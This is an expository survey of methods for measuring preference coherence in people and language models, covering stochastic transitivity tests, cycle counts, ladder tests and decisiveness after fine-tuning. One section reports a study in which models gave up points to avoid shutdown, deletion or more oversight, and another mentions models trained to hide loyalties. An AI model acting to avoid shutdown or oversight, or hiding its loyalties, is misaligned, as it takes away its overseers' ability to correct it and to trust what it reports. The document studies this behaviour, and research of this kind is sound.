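The coin tosser passes every test in the table, so anything that pushes choice probabilities towards one half makes the mixture test easier to pass. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave 20 open-weight models choices between gambles under 30 conditions. When they raised the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, the average number of conditions in which choices fit a mixture rose from 25.2 to 28.1. They attribute the increase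 to choices moving closer to coin tosses.

### Human choices once noise is modelled

Regenwetter and colleagues used the mixture test to re-examine the evidence that people have cyclic preferences. They tested 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people and found only four significant violations at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. The best-known evidence for cycles comes from a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky with gambles whose prizes fell slightly as the chance of winning rose. Tversky had picked eight of his 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, but only one of the eight significantly violated the mixture model.

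Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 18 people they had not selected in this way. Each person chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets of five. Only two of the 54 data sets violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same person. Counted round by round, these two had 29 and 46 cyclic triads out of 200. Some data sets that fit the model had more, up to 55, so the number of cycles was a poor guide to whether a mixture of rankings could explain the choices.

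*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* applies the same test to patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe. As its title suggests, such damage can make preferences less stable without making them cyclic.

On the other side, Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. Their model, in which people compare the gambles one feature at a time, fit most people's choices very well. Comparing gambles this way can produce truly cyclic preferences. The two findings are compatible, because a mixture of rankings can also violate weak stochastic transitivity.

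Choice rates alone can't always settle which explanation is right. An agent could have the cyclic preferences a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a two thirds of the time and the opposite cycle one third of the time. Its choice rates would be the same as the first adviser's, but it would never be coherent. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ask all three questions on the same day. Only the agent's answers will then form a cycle, and they will do so every time.

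### Seven language models and four lists

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether a single ranking plus noise can explain the choices of seven open-weight models. They used four lists of 50 items:

- jokes, where the model picks the funnier one;
- people in the path of a runaway car, where it picks the one to sacrifice;
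- American cities, where it picks the one with more inhabitants;
- radioactive isotopes, where it picks the one with the longer half-life.

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a list several times, with four different wordings and in both orders.

To measure violations of strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla and colleagues arranged the items in each triad by their overall win rates. If the top item beat the bottom one less often than the larger of the two neighbouring win rates, they recorded the shortfall, and otherwise they recorded zero. They then averaged over all triads. Some shortfall is likely even for an agent that satisfies the condition, because a limited number of answers gives only approximate choice rates. They estimated this amount as follows:

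1. They fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their overall win rates. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell as the gap grew.
2. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of answers for each pair.
3. They calculated the average shortfall in each simulated data set and compared it with the real one.

The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every combination of model and list. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order to check whether either could explain this. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. The very small excesses may be partly due to the curve, because gaps in win rates only approximate differences in underlying scores.

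Fixing the order, however, leaves position bias in place and can even create violations. Suppose a Bradley–Terry agent has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and an order effect of β = 1. If the researcher always lists c before a and a before b, the agent chooses a over b 88% of the time, b over c 50% of the time, and a over c 73% of the time. This breaks strong stochastic transitivity, although the agent has a single ranking. Averaging over both orders restores the condition if the bias is the same for every pair. The pooled data balance the orders but also mix the four wordings, so a better control would keep the wording fixed and average over the orders.

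Chawla and colleagues also fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and some purely random answers. The effective number of components, which is 1 when one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out, ranged from 1.00 to 4.89. The mixture usually predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, and it improved the predictions most for the runaway car and the isotopes.

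In eight of the 28 combinations, though, the fit put essentially all the weight on one component. For Gemma 4 31B on the runaway car, for example, one component was enough, yet the excess shortfall was 3.3 percentage points. A mixture of rankings can't explain the excess in these cases, but position bias might, because it has its full effect when the order is fixed but mostly cancels in the pooled data used for the fits.

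### Rejecting equal noise doesn't reject a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices. But strong stochastic transitivity follows from a single ranking only if the noise is equally large for every option. Take a Thurstone model in which a, b and c have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise has standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The probability of choosing x over y is

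Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where m is the average score, σ the standard deviation and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. The agent chooses a over b almost always, b over c 54% of the time, and a over c 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be almost 100%. The agent nevertheless has a single ranking of average scores, and its majority choices agree with it.

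Chawla and colleagues list the utility fits in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) among models with equally distributed noise. But those fits give every option its own variance, so a violation of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't contradict them.

A milder condition would be a better test of such models. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons*, a study of how worms choose between odours, uses moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires P(a,c) to be at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c). Every Thurstone model with independent noise satisfies it, whatever the variances. The score gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c, while the square root for a and c is at most the sum of the other two square roots. The ratio for a and c is therefore at least the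 smaller of the other two ratios.

A cycle of majority choices violates even the moderate condition. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. If this cycle isn't a sampling accident, no Thurstone model with independent noise can explain it. But a list of 50 items has 19,600 triads, and one example doesn't show how common such cycles are.

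An agent with one noisy ranking can also have the same choice rates as a mixture of several rankings. Each time the Thurstone agent adds noise to its scores, the noisy scores rank the options. In the example, the ranking is abc 54% of the time, cab 42% and acb 4%. Mixing these three rankings in those proportions gives exactly the same choice rates as an agent with one ranking and an erratic opinion of c.

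Some of the fitted mixtures look much like this. DeepSeek-R1 14B's largest component ranks Denver 41st of the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular facts, but the pattern could equally come from one ranking with a very uncertain estimate for Denver. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across comparisons.

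### Seven moral principles

*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoids sampling error in its test by reading the probabilities of the models' answers directly. Each set contained seven moral vignettes, each describing a violation of a different principle, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. Five models picked the morally worse violation in each of the 21 pairs in each of the 12 sets (six levels of severity, each in two orders).

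The researchers used three standards. The first requires the model to follow a single ranking with a probability of at least one half on each pair, which amounts to weak stochastic transitivity. The second raises this minimum to 90%. The third requires some mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings to reproduce the choice probabilities.

| Standard | Sets that passed (of 60) | GPT-5.2 (of 12) | DeepSeek V3.2 (of 12) |
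|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, at least 50% on every pair | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| One ranking, at least 90% on every pair | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Mixture of rankings | 13 | 5 | 5 |

Choices made by coin toss would form a ranking of seven options only 0.24% of the time, so 36 passes is far above chance. The models' choices do have structure, though it is usually weak. The 13 passes for the mixture are harder to interpret, because near misses count as failures. For example, a model fails if it chooses a over b and b over c 99% of the time, but a over c only 97% of the time.

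Reversing the order of the vignettes changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of those 26, Grok's ranking was almost completely reversed. Choices driven by position can form a ranking in each order separately, as they do for the agent that always picks the first option. Passing the first standard in one order is therefore weak evidence that a model ranks the principles at all.

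Averaging over all 12 sets made the models look much more coherent. Four of the five then passed both the 50% standard and the mixture test. Gemini's choices didn't fit a mixture in any of its 12 individual sets, but their average did. If every set passes the mixture test, the average must pass too, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. But the average can also pass when the individual sets fail. With weak stochastic transitivity, averaging can turn passes into a failure or failures into a pass.

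### Is a mixture of rankings incoherent?

The first adviser has one aim, to walk less, which leads to different rankings on different days. She isn't incoherent in any ordinary sense. If we describe the options more finely, for example as "the library on a Monday", she has a single ranking of all of them. If we treated her majority choices as her preferences, her reversal distance would be 1, even though it is 0 on each day.

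A language model that draws its ranking at random has no such reason to switch, and it can lose money by switching. Suppose an agent ranks three options *abc* half the time and *cba* the other half, and will pay a dollar for any swap it currently favours. If the agent holds *a*, a trader can sell it a swap to *c* when it ranks *c* first, then sell it a swap back to *a* when the ranking reverses. The agent pays two dollars to end up where it started, although its preferences are never cyclic and its majority choices form no cycle either. The adviser might also pay for each change of venue, but she would get a shorter walk every time.

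It seems best to call this instability and measure it separately from incoherence. A natural measure is the Kemeny distance between an agent's rankings on different occasions. Any two of the adviser's three rankings disagree on two pairs, and each disagreement counts as 2, so the distance between them is 4. Each ranking is itself consistent, so its distance from the nearest consistent ranking is 0.

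This separation is useful only if a model keeps one ranking long enough for someone to observe it, and Song and colleagues' results are discouraging. They gave 12 of their models a record of their ten most recent choices before each new question, which should make it easier to keep to one ranking. At least for these models and gambles, seeing earlier choices made later ones less consistent. The average number of conditions that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number fell for every model.

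## Measurements of preference coherence in AI systems

Early tests of language models borrowed budget experiments from economics. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong, 2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its efficiency scores were higher than those of human subjects but were sensitive to the wording of the questions. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and budget problems cover a narrow range of preferences. Later studies mostly ask models to compare pairs of options from more varied lists, and they call several different quantities coherence.

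### Cycles among 500 outcomes

In February 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models to compare 500 possible outcomes. Some were small, such as receiving a kayak, and others were as large as an asteroid devastating the Earth. For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged over both orders of presentation. They then compared three quantities with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

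- Average confidence, meaning how far the choice rates were from 50%, rose with the MMLU score.
- The share of cyclic triads in a random sample fell, and was below 1% for the largest models.
- A Thurstone model fitted to some of the pairs predicted the majority choice on other pairs more accurately for the more capable models.

A rate below 1% is very low, since coin tosses would make 25% of triads cyclic. If all pairs were equally hard, an agent with a consistent ranking would have to get fewer than about 1% of comparisons wrong to match it. But pairs on this list vary in difficulty, and most random triads mix outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid, so the result is weak evidence of how consistently a model ranks outcomes close in value.

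Some AI models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for, and averaging over both orders turns this position bias into a 50% choice rate. Mazeika and colleagues argue that such a model is indifferent and has no other way to express this when it must answer "A" or "B". Their evidence is that utility models predict held-out choices much better after averaging. But averaging would improve prediction whatever caused the bias, because a utility model with no term for order can't predict choices that depend on order. An AI model with a mild preference that position bias overrides would also have a 50% choice rate after averaging.

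### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model choosing between descriptions of outcomes doesn't have to act on its choice. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested 20 models that had to start or complete whatever they chose. In one experiment, the model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark covering 44 occupations, and began work. The researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

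The 200 questions came in 20 groups of ten, and each model compared every pair within a group. This gives 2,400 complete triads from 900 comparisons, far more than 900 randomly sampled pairs would. Across the 20 models, the logarithm of the cycle rate correlated at −0.67 with an index of general capability.

Part of this trend comes from position bias. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the least capable models, had 257 to 1 odds of choosing whichever professional task came first when the tasks were otherwise equally attractive. After models with a strong bias were excluded, the correlation for the questions weakened to −0.60 among the remaining 14 models. The rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, was −0.43 and no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

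Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues would classify the same choices as indifference. A model that always picks the first option would therefore look highly cyclic under Wang and colleagues' random ordering but perfectly indifferent under Mazeika and colleagues' method. This means cycle rates from the two studies are not comparable, even though both fall as capability rises.

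A second reason for caution is that each model in the newer study saw each pair only once, so random variation in its answers could create cycles. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger models had stronger preferences, with fitted choice rates further from 50%. Stronger preferences produce fewer accidental reversals and hence fewer cycles, even if the underlying ranking is no more consistent. The decline in cycles among stronger models may therefore largely reflect their stronger preferences, and only repeating the questions could separate the two effects.

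### Ladders of better and better outcomes

A low cycle rate on a fixed list doesn't show how a model would respond to small changes in the options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* by writing three worse and three better versions of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. They varied one property at a time, such as the severity of a recession. This gave seven versions of each outcome, ordered from worst to best, with the original in the middle.

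An AI judge, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 ladders, and 100 passed. The researchers then compared every rung with the same 30 alternatives from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times, 10 in each order. This gives a curve of seven choice rates, one per rung, for each ladder and alternative. If the model's preferences are coherent, the curve should never fall as the ladder statement gets better.

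Across 16 configurations, an average of 59.5% of curves met this standard. But when the models compared two rungs of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 90.8% to 99.4% of the time. So a model would usually prefer rung 5 to rung 4, but might choose rung 5 less often than rung 4 when each was compared with the same third outcome.

These failures can occur with very low cycle rates. Suppose a model chooses successive rungs over an alternative s at rates of 60%, 65%, 70%, 65%, 75%, 80% and 90%. The curve fails because it drops between the third and fourth rungs. But the model chooses every rung over s more than half the time, so its majority choices contain no cycle. A drop creates a cycle only if it crosses 50%, as when the model prefers rung 4 to s, s to rung 5, and rung 5 to rung 4.

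Even a drop that crosses 50% may produce few cycles. A seven-rung ladder has 21 pairs of rungs, and each pair forms one triad with s. If a single pair of neighbouring rungs is in the wrong order relative to s, only one of these 21 triads is cyclic. If all the failed curves were of this kind, the average failure rate of 40.5% would mean that about 1.9% of such triads are cyclic. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the best score, the figure would be below 1%.

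The ladder test is also much stricter, since one drop in six steps is enough to fail. If drops were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a drop at only about 8% of steps. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted each set of choice rates with the closest curve that never falls. On average, this curve explained 93% of the variation, so most of the drops were small compared with the overall pattern.

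A drop from 70% to 65% breaks strong stochastic transitivity if the model reliably prefers the higher rung. Chawla and colleagues found violations of the same condition in their four lists. But a single ranking with unequal noise can also break it, so while the ladder results show that the models' choice rates don't follow a simple pattern, they don't show that 40% of the models' value judgements contradict each other.

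The test also has a weakness in the other direction, because it passes flat curves. An agent that always picks the first option chooses every rung 50% of the time after averaging over both orders, so all its curves pass. An agent that rejects every rung of a ladder in favour of the alternative also passes. An agent that tosses a coin for each answer would pass only about 0.2% of the time. Flatness may partly explain the high scores of Claude Opus 4.6, because its average curves barely rose from the bottom rung to the top.

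### Reasoning and size on the ladder test

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning, which means writing out a line of thought before answering.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
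| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the share for five models and lowered it for GLM-4.5. Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, slightly beat GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, but did not test this.

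It is less clear that reasoning makes preferences more coherent. In a test for an upward trend in each curve, the share of curves with a significant trend fell for all three GPT-5.4 models when reasoning was on, from 86.1% to 76.8% for Nano. Some of the gain in pass rate may come from flat curves, which pass without showing any sensitivity to the ladder. Reporting the pass rate among curves that clearly rise would help to separate this effect from a real gain in coherence.

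The largest gap in the study is between two versions of GLM-4.5. For the base model, which was trained only to predict text, 10.1% of curves passed, compared with 79.5% for the finished model without reasoning. Later training may add coherence, but a difference in scoring could explain much of the gap. The researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave each answer, while they counted the finished model's answers. Counts often tie, and ties pass, but probabilities almost never tie exactly, so a nearly flat curve based on probabilities will usually fail. The closest non-falling curve fits the base model's choice rates slightly better than the finished model's, at 96.4% against 95.7%.

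Scores also differed between topics. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves passed for ladders about life and species, compared with 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about values in their training data. However, life and species had only four ladders, personal freedom had three, and religion, which also scored low, had one, so a few badly constructed ladders could account for the difference.

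### Points or survival

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) varied the intensity of a consequence in a similar way, but attached it to a game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the stated goal is to maximize points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion, more human oversight or less computing power. The penalty's severity runs from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time instead. Each of eight models played every version 50 times at each severity.

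Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent trade-offs in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence (10.4%). In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up points gradually as restrictions on its capabilities became more severe. The other four showed a sharp switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the points when the severity of deletion was low and avoided deletion at higher levels. They found weak trade-offs in 17 combinations and no trade-off in the remaining 26.

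However, the absence of a trade-off is not evidence of incoherence. A model that always picks 3 may care more about points than about the penalty, and a utility function can represent those preferences exactly. The instructions in this game tell the model to maximize points, so a model that ignores the prospect of increased oversight or the offer of free time is following them.

The "weak" category also contains some large effects. GPT-4o's rate of choosing its usual option varied by 90 percentage points as capability restrictions became more severe, but the change counted as weak because the pattern was irregular. The strongest categories, like the ladder test, require choice rates to move in one direction throughout, here over 11 levels of severity. The 10.4% therefore measures how often models respond to consequences for themselves by trading off points smoothly or switching once, so it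 isn't comparable to a cycle rate of 1%.

### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (June 2026) tested whether seven models work harder for outcomes with higher utility, as one might expect if a utility function predicts their choices. They first had each model compare policies and numbers of lives saved, then fitted a Thurstone model to the choices. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type.

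Their outcomes included simple ladders, such as saving 1, 2 or 60 giant pandas. Within each species, religion or nationality, the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This result is much better than the one on the ladder test, but the test is also easier, because numbers are simple to compare and a fit that pools thousands of choices smooths out drops in individual curves.

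Zhou and Ackerman then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Three AI judges, who did not see the promised outcomes, compared entries written for outcomes in the top third of that model's ranking with entries written for those in the bottom third.

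| Difference between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for preferred outcomes, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%, so the result is null. The test was sensitive enough to detect changes in effort, since a direct plea for effort significantly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Outcomes with much higher utility didn't do noticeably better than those with slightly higher utility, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

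A good fit therefore shows that one ranking describes the model's choices between outcomes, but not that the model acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The findings don't conflict, because those answers were also choices between outcomes.

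The lack of extra effort doesn't violate transitivity or any other condition for a utility function. A model with a consistent ranking may not believe that the sponsor exists, or may write to the same standard unless the prompt asks for more. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that rankings from such comparisons shouldn't count as evidence of incentives, which seems right for these tasks.

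### Decisiveness before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can study how training affects a model's preferences by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set. Comparing different models can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in design, data and size. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, while the share of open-ended questions on which it named its highest-utility option fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. These figures show that training can change a model's preferences, but they don't measure whether those preferences became more consistent.

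*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note from Arcadia Alignment, looked at consistency more directly. A model organism is a model that researchers have given an unusual trait in order to study it. Arcadia Alignment tested three kinds, comparing each model with the one it was trained from: models trained to adopt characters such as a poet, models trained to hide loyalties, and models that behaved badly after training on a narrow set of harmful examples.

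Nearly every altered model lost decisiveness. Models trained on harmful examples lost it at every size, although the loss was smaller for weak models, which were less decisive to begin with. Most of the altered models still did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less well. Among unaltered models of the same family, decisiveness rose with capability, which Arcadia Alignment took as a sign that the measure works.

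Decisiveness comes from the probabilities that a fitted utility model gives for each pair. If p̂(a,b) is the fitted probability of choosing a over b, and N is the number of pairs, then

decisiveness = (2/N) Σ |p̂(a,b) − ½|.

Wang and colleagues' measure of preference strength is the same average without the factor of 2, so it runs from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the fitted model predicts every choice with certainty.

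Low decisiveness doesn't distinguish indifference from cyclic preferences. An agent that is indifferent between all options has fitted probabilities of one half, so its decisiveness is 0. An agent that always prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a also has a decisiveness of 0, although its preferences are as strong as they can be. This is because a Bradley–Terry fit must give each option the same expected number of wins as in the data. Here each option wins once, so all three get equal Bradley–Terry scores and every fitted probability is one half.

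| Agent | Reversal distance | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks six options consistently, without errors | 0 | 1 |
| Set X | 1 | 0.59 |
| Set Y | 2 | 0.60 |
| Bradley–Terry agent whose higher-scored option wins 60% of the time on average | 0 | 0.20 |
| Cyclic triad, without errors | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent between all options | 0 | 0 |

Sets X and Y get nearly the same score even though Y needs twice as many reversals. The agent with weak preferences scores far below both, although its ranking is consistent. The values for X and Y again assume a Bradley–Terry fit. A Thurstone model with a separate variance for each option can treat the cyclic triad differently, by fitting a ≻ b perfectly and giving c so much noise that both of its comparisons have a predicted probability near 1/2. The score is then 1/3, although the agent's preferences are just as cyclic.

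A fall in decisiveness after fine-tuning could mean more cycles, weaker preferences, noisier answers or more position bias. For example, if a fine-tuned model starts to choose by position in 30% of cases, its decisiveness, averaged over both orders, falls by roughly 30% even though its ranking hasn't changed.

Failure to follow the answer format could have a similar effect. In Zhou and Ackerman's fits, which use Mazeika and colleagues' method, an answer that is neither "A" nor "B" counts as half a vote for each. If Arcadia Alignment's fits do the same, a model that gives neither answer looks indifferent between the two options. Since the altered models also became worse at following instructions, the share of unusable answers would be worth reporting beside the score.

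Online commenters dispute the claim that the models are badly damaged. A developer of AuditBench, the collection that includes the models with hidden loyalties, pointed out that its models had learned to answer in a new chat format, without reasoning. This probably explains why the versions built on Qwen, a model that normally reasons, handled reasoning badly. The developer added that the collection's main results came from models built on Llama. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test for a chat model, that the losses on MMLU were mostly tiny, and that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well.

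That commenter thought decisiveness might reflect something real, and none of the replies offers another explanation for its fall. The fall is probably genuine, but the tests don't show what caused it. Counting cycles and repeated answers in the same models would help. A control model given the same amount of fine-tuning on ordinary data would also help, since any further fine-tuning might weaken a model's preferences.

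### Inconsistent answers and inconsistent preferences

Some research uses "incoherence" for a property of answers to questions that have a correct answer. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from January 2026, splits a model's error into bias, which is the part that stays the same when the model tries again, and variance, which is the part that changes. It defines incoherence as

variance / (squared bias + variance).

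The paper reports that errors become more incoherent in this sense the longer models reason or act, though a resampling study from October 2026 disputes its findings. Even if the findings hold, they don't contradict the gains from reasoning on the ladder test, because the paper and the ladder test measure different things. An agent with set Y has no variance if it gives the same 15 answers every time, and an agent with a consistent ranking can have high variance if its choices are noisy.

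The ratio can also rise while a model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and its variance from 0.03 to 0.02, its incoherence rises from 25% to 67%. The model is more accurate and its answers vary less, but variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

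## Which measures suit tracking AI systems over training

Suppose a developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and asks two of them the same 15 questions about holidays and dental procedures. The earlier checkpoint gives the answers in set Y, and the later one gives those in set X. Whether the model has become more coherent depends on the measure.

| Measure | Set Y (earlier) | Set X (later) | Apparent trend |
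|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal distance | 2 | 1 | More coherent |
| Minimum cost index | 0.17 | 0.08 | More coherent |
| Cyclic triads | 2 | 4 | Less coherent |
| Strength left unexplained by HodgeRank | 40% | 58% | Less coherent |
| Loss per trade, at $1 a swap | $1 | $1 | No change |
| Efficiency index | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |

Measures also give different results on real answers. In the ladder test of Ajayi and colleagues, only 59.5% of the curves never fell, but 77% of cases showed a significant upward trend.

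Improbable Research's *Measuring a person’s incoherence* quotes the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, who argues that there is no absolute measure of incoherence. People want to measure it for different reasons, which impose conflicting requirements, so how incoherent we should call someone depends on why we are asking. Bright was writing about probabilities, but sets X and Y show that the same is true of preferences. Someone deciding whether to let a model trade should measure how much a counterparty could extract from it. A developer who wants to know whether one utility function describes the model better than it did a month ago should measure repair or fit.

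### What tracking requires

For that second purpose, a measure should meet seven requirements:

- It is zero exactly when the preference set is representable. HodgeRank fails here when the answers record only which option won.
- Its value for random answers is known, so that readers can tell how far a score is from chance.
- It separates indifference from incoherence, because training may make a model care less about some choices without making it contradict itself.
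- It allows for noise. Otherwise a checkpoint that answers more erratically will seem to have more cycles in its underlying preferences.
- Its values are comparable across checkpoints, which requires the same options, wording and number of answers each time.
- A sample of pairs is enough to estimate it, or at least to put useful limits on it.
- An agent can't get a good score by a trivial strategy, such as ranking the options alphabetically.

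### Tests that are too easy to pass

Economists have worked on the last of these problems for decades. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that consumers may pass a consistency test because the theory is right or because the test is so undemanding that nearly anyone would pass.

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring a test's power by simulating consumers who choose at random from the same budgets and finding the share who fail the test. With only two budgets, the power is zero if everything affordable under one is also affordable under the other with money to spare, because the two choices cannot contradict each other. A chain of 199 comparisons between 200 options also has zero power, because no set of answers to it can be contradictory.

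Beatty and Crawford combine a test's power with its actual results, using a measure of predictive success that Reinhard Selten devised in 1991. The measure is the share of real subjects who pass minus the share of random choosers who pass. A value near 1 means people pass a test that random choosers fail, and a value near 0 means people do no better than chance.

*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reports the figures needed to calculate it for two experiments, one on sharing money and one on gambles.

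| Experiment and standard | Subjects who pass | Random choosers who pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing, no violations | 91% | 25% | 0.66 |
| Gambles, no violations | 56% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Sharing, efficiency of at least 0.95 | 98% | 41% | 0.57 |
| Gambles, efficiency of at least 0.95 | 86% | 20% | 0.66 |

With the exact standard, consistency predicts behaviour better in the sharing experiment, but if we tolerate small violations, it predicts behaviour better in the gambling experiment. A researcher should therefore choose the tolerance before seeing the data. The usual cut-offs have little justification. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) recount in *Are consumers rational?* that Varian suggested 0.95 but admitted his reasons were mainly sentimental.

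Uniformly random choices may also be the wrong baseline. Andreoni and colleagues show that a test can have high power against such choices and still be weak if the budgets cross far from where people choose. Lists that mix very different options, such as kayaks and asteroid strikes, have a similar weakness.

Cherchye and colleagues avoid the problem by using the consumer's own choices. They keep the budgets fixed, shuffle the proportions in which the consumer bought the goods, and recalculate the efficiency index for each shuffle. If the consumer chose at random, the real index is equally likely to fall anywhere among the shuffled ones. A natural counterpart for pairwise choices is to keep each pair's choice rate as far from 50% as it was, but toss a coin to decide which option it favours. This preserves how decisive the model is while removing any ranking of the options.

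It also helps to simulate agents that are only partly random. *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests* (Hjertstrand, 2021) does this for consumers who allocate a fraction of their spending at random. If an agent has a consistent ranking but answers 20% of questions by coin toss, it gets 10% of its answers wrong, and 9% of its triads are cyclic. For a checkpoint with that rate, "about as cyclic as 20% random answering" is easier to interpret than the 9% alone.

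None of this detects an agent that ranks options alphabetically, because such an agent scores far better than chance. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) notes that any behaviour fits some utility function, including always taking the option labelled "A". The best defence is to describe each option in two ways, because an alphabetical ranker puts "a week in Athens" near the top and "seven days in the Greek capital" near the bottom. The list should also include some pairs with an obvious answer, such as receiving $20 or $10.

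### How the measures compare

The next table applies the main requirements to each family of measures.

| Measure | Zero exactly when representable? | Known chance level? | Works with a sample of pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triads | Yes, for complete sets without ties | Yes, 25% | Yes, if the sample consists of whole triads |
| Reversal distance | Yes, for complete sets without ties | By simulation | Gives a lower bound only |
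| Kemeny distance to the nearest acyclic relation | Yes, if a representation may leave gaps | By simulation | Gives a lower bound only |
| Best-fit error | Usually not | 50% for predicting new choices | Yes |
| Rate of sure loss | Yes, for stated probabilities | By simulation | Gives a lower bound only |
| Budget indices | Some fail when there are exact ties | By simulation for the chosen budgets | Partly |
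| Jeffrey-Bolker distance | Yes | Yes, for simple triples | Yes, for simple triples |

Reversal distance is the best main measure when the list is short enough to ask about every pair. It gives equal weight to each comparison that has to change, however far apart the two options are. The triad count gives much more weight to a reversal between distant options, such as f ≻ a, so a developer who saw only the triads might think training had changed far more than one answer. For lists of hundreds of options, the triad share is the better choice because it is easy to compute, its chance level doesn't depend on the length of the list, and a sample estimates it well. If both measures fall, the trend is probably real. If they move in opposite directions, the developer should check whether the contradictions are between neighbouring or distant options.

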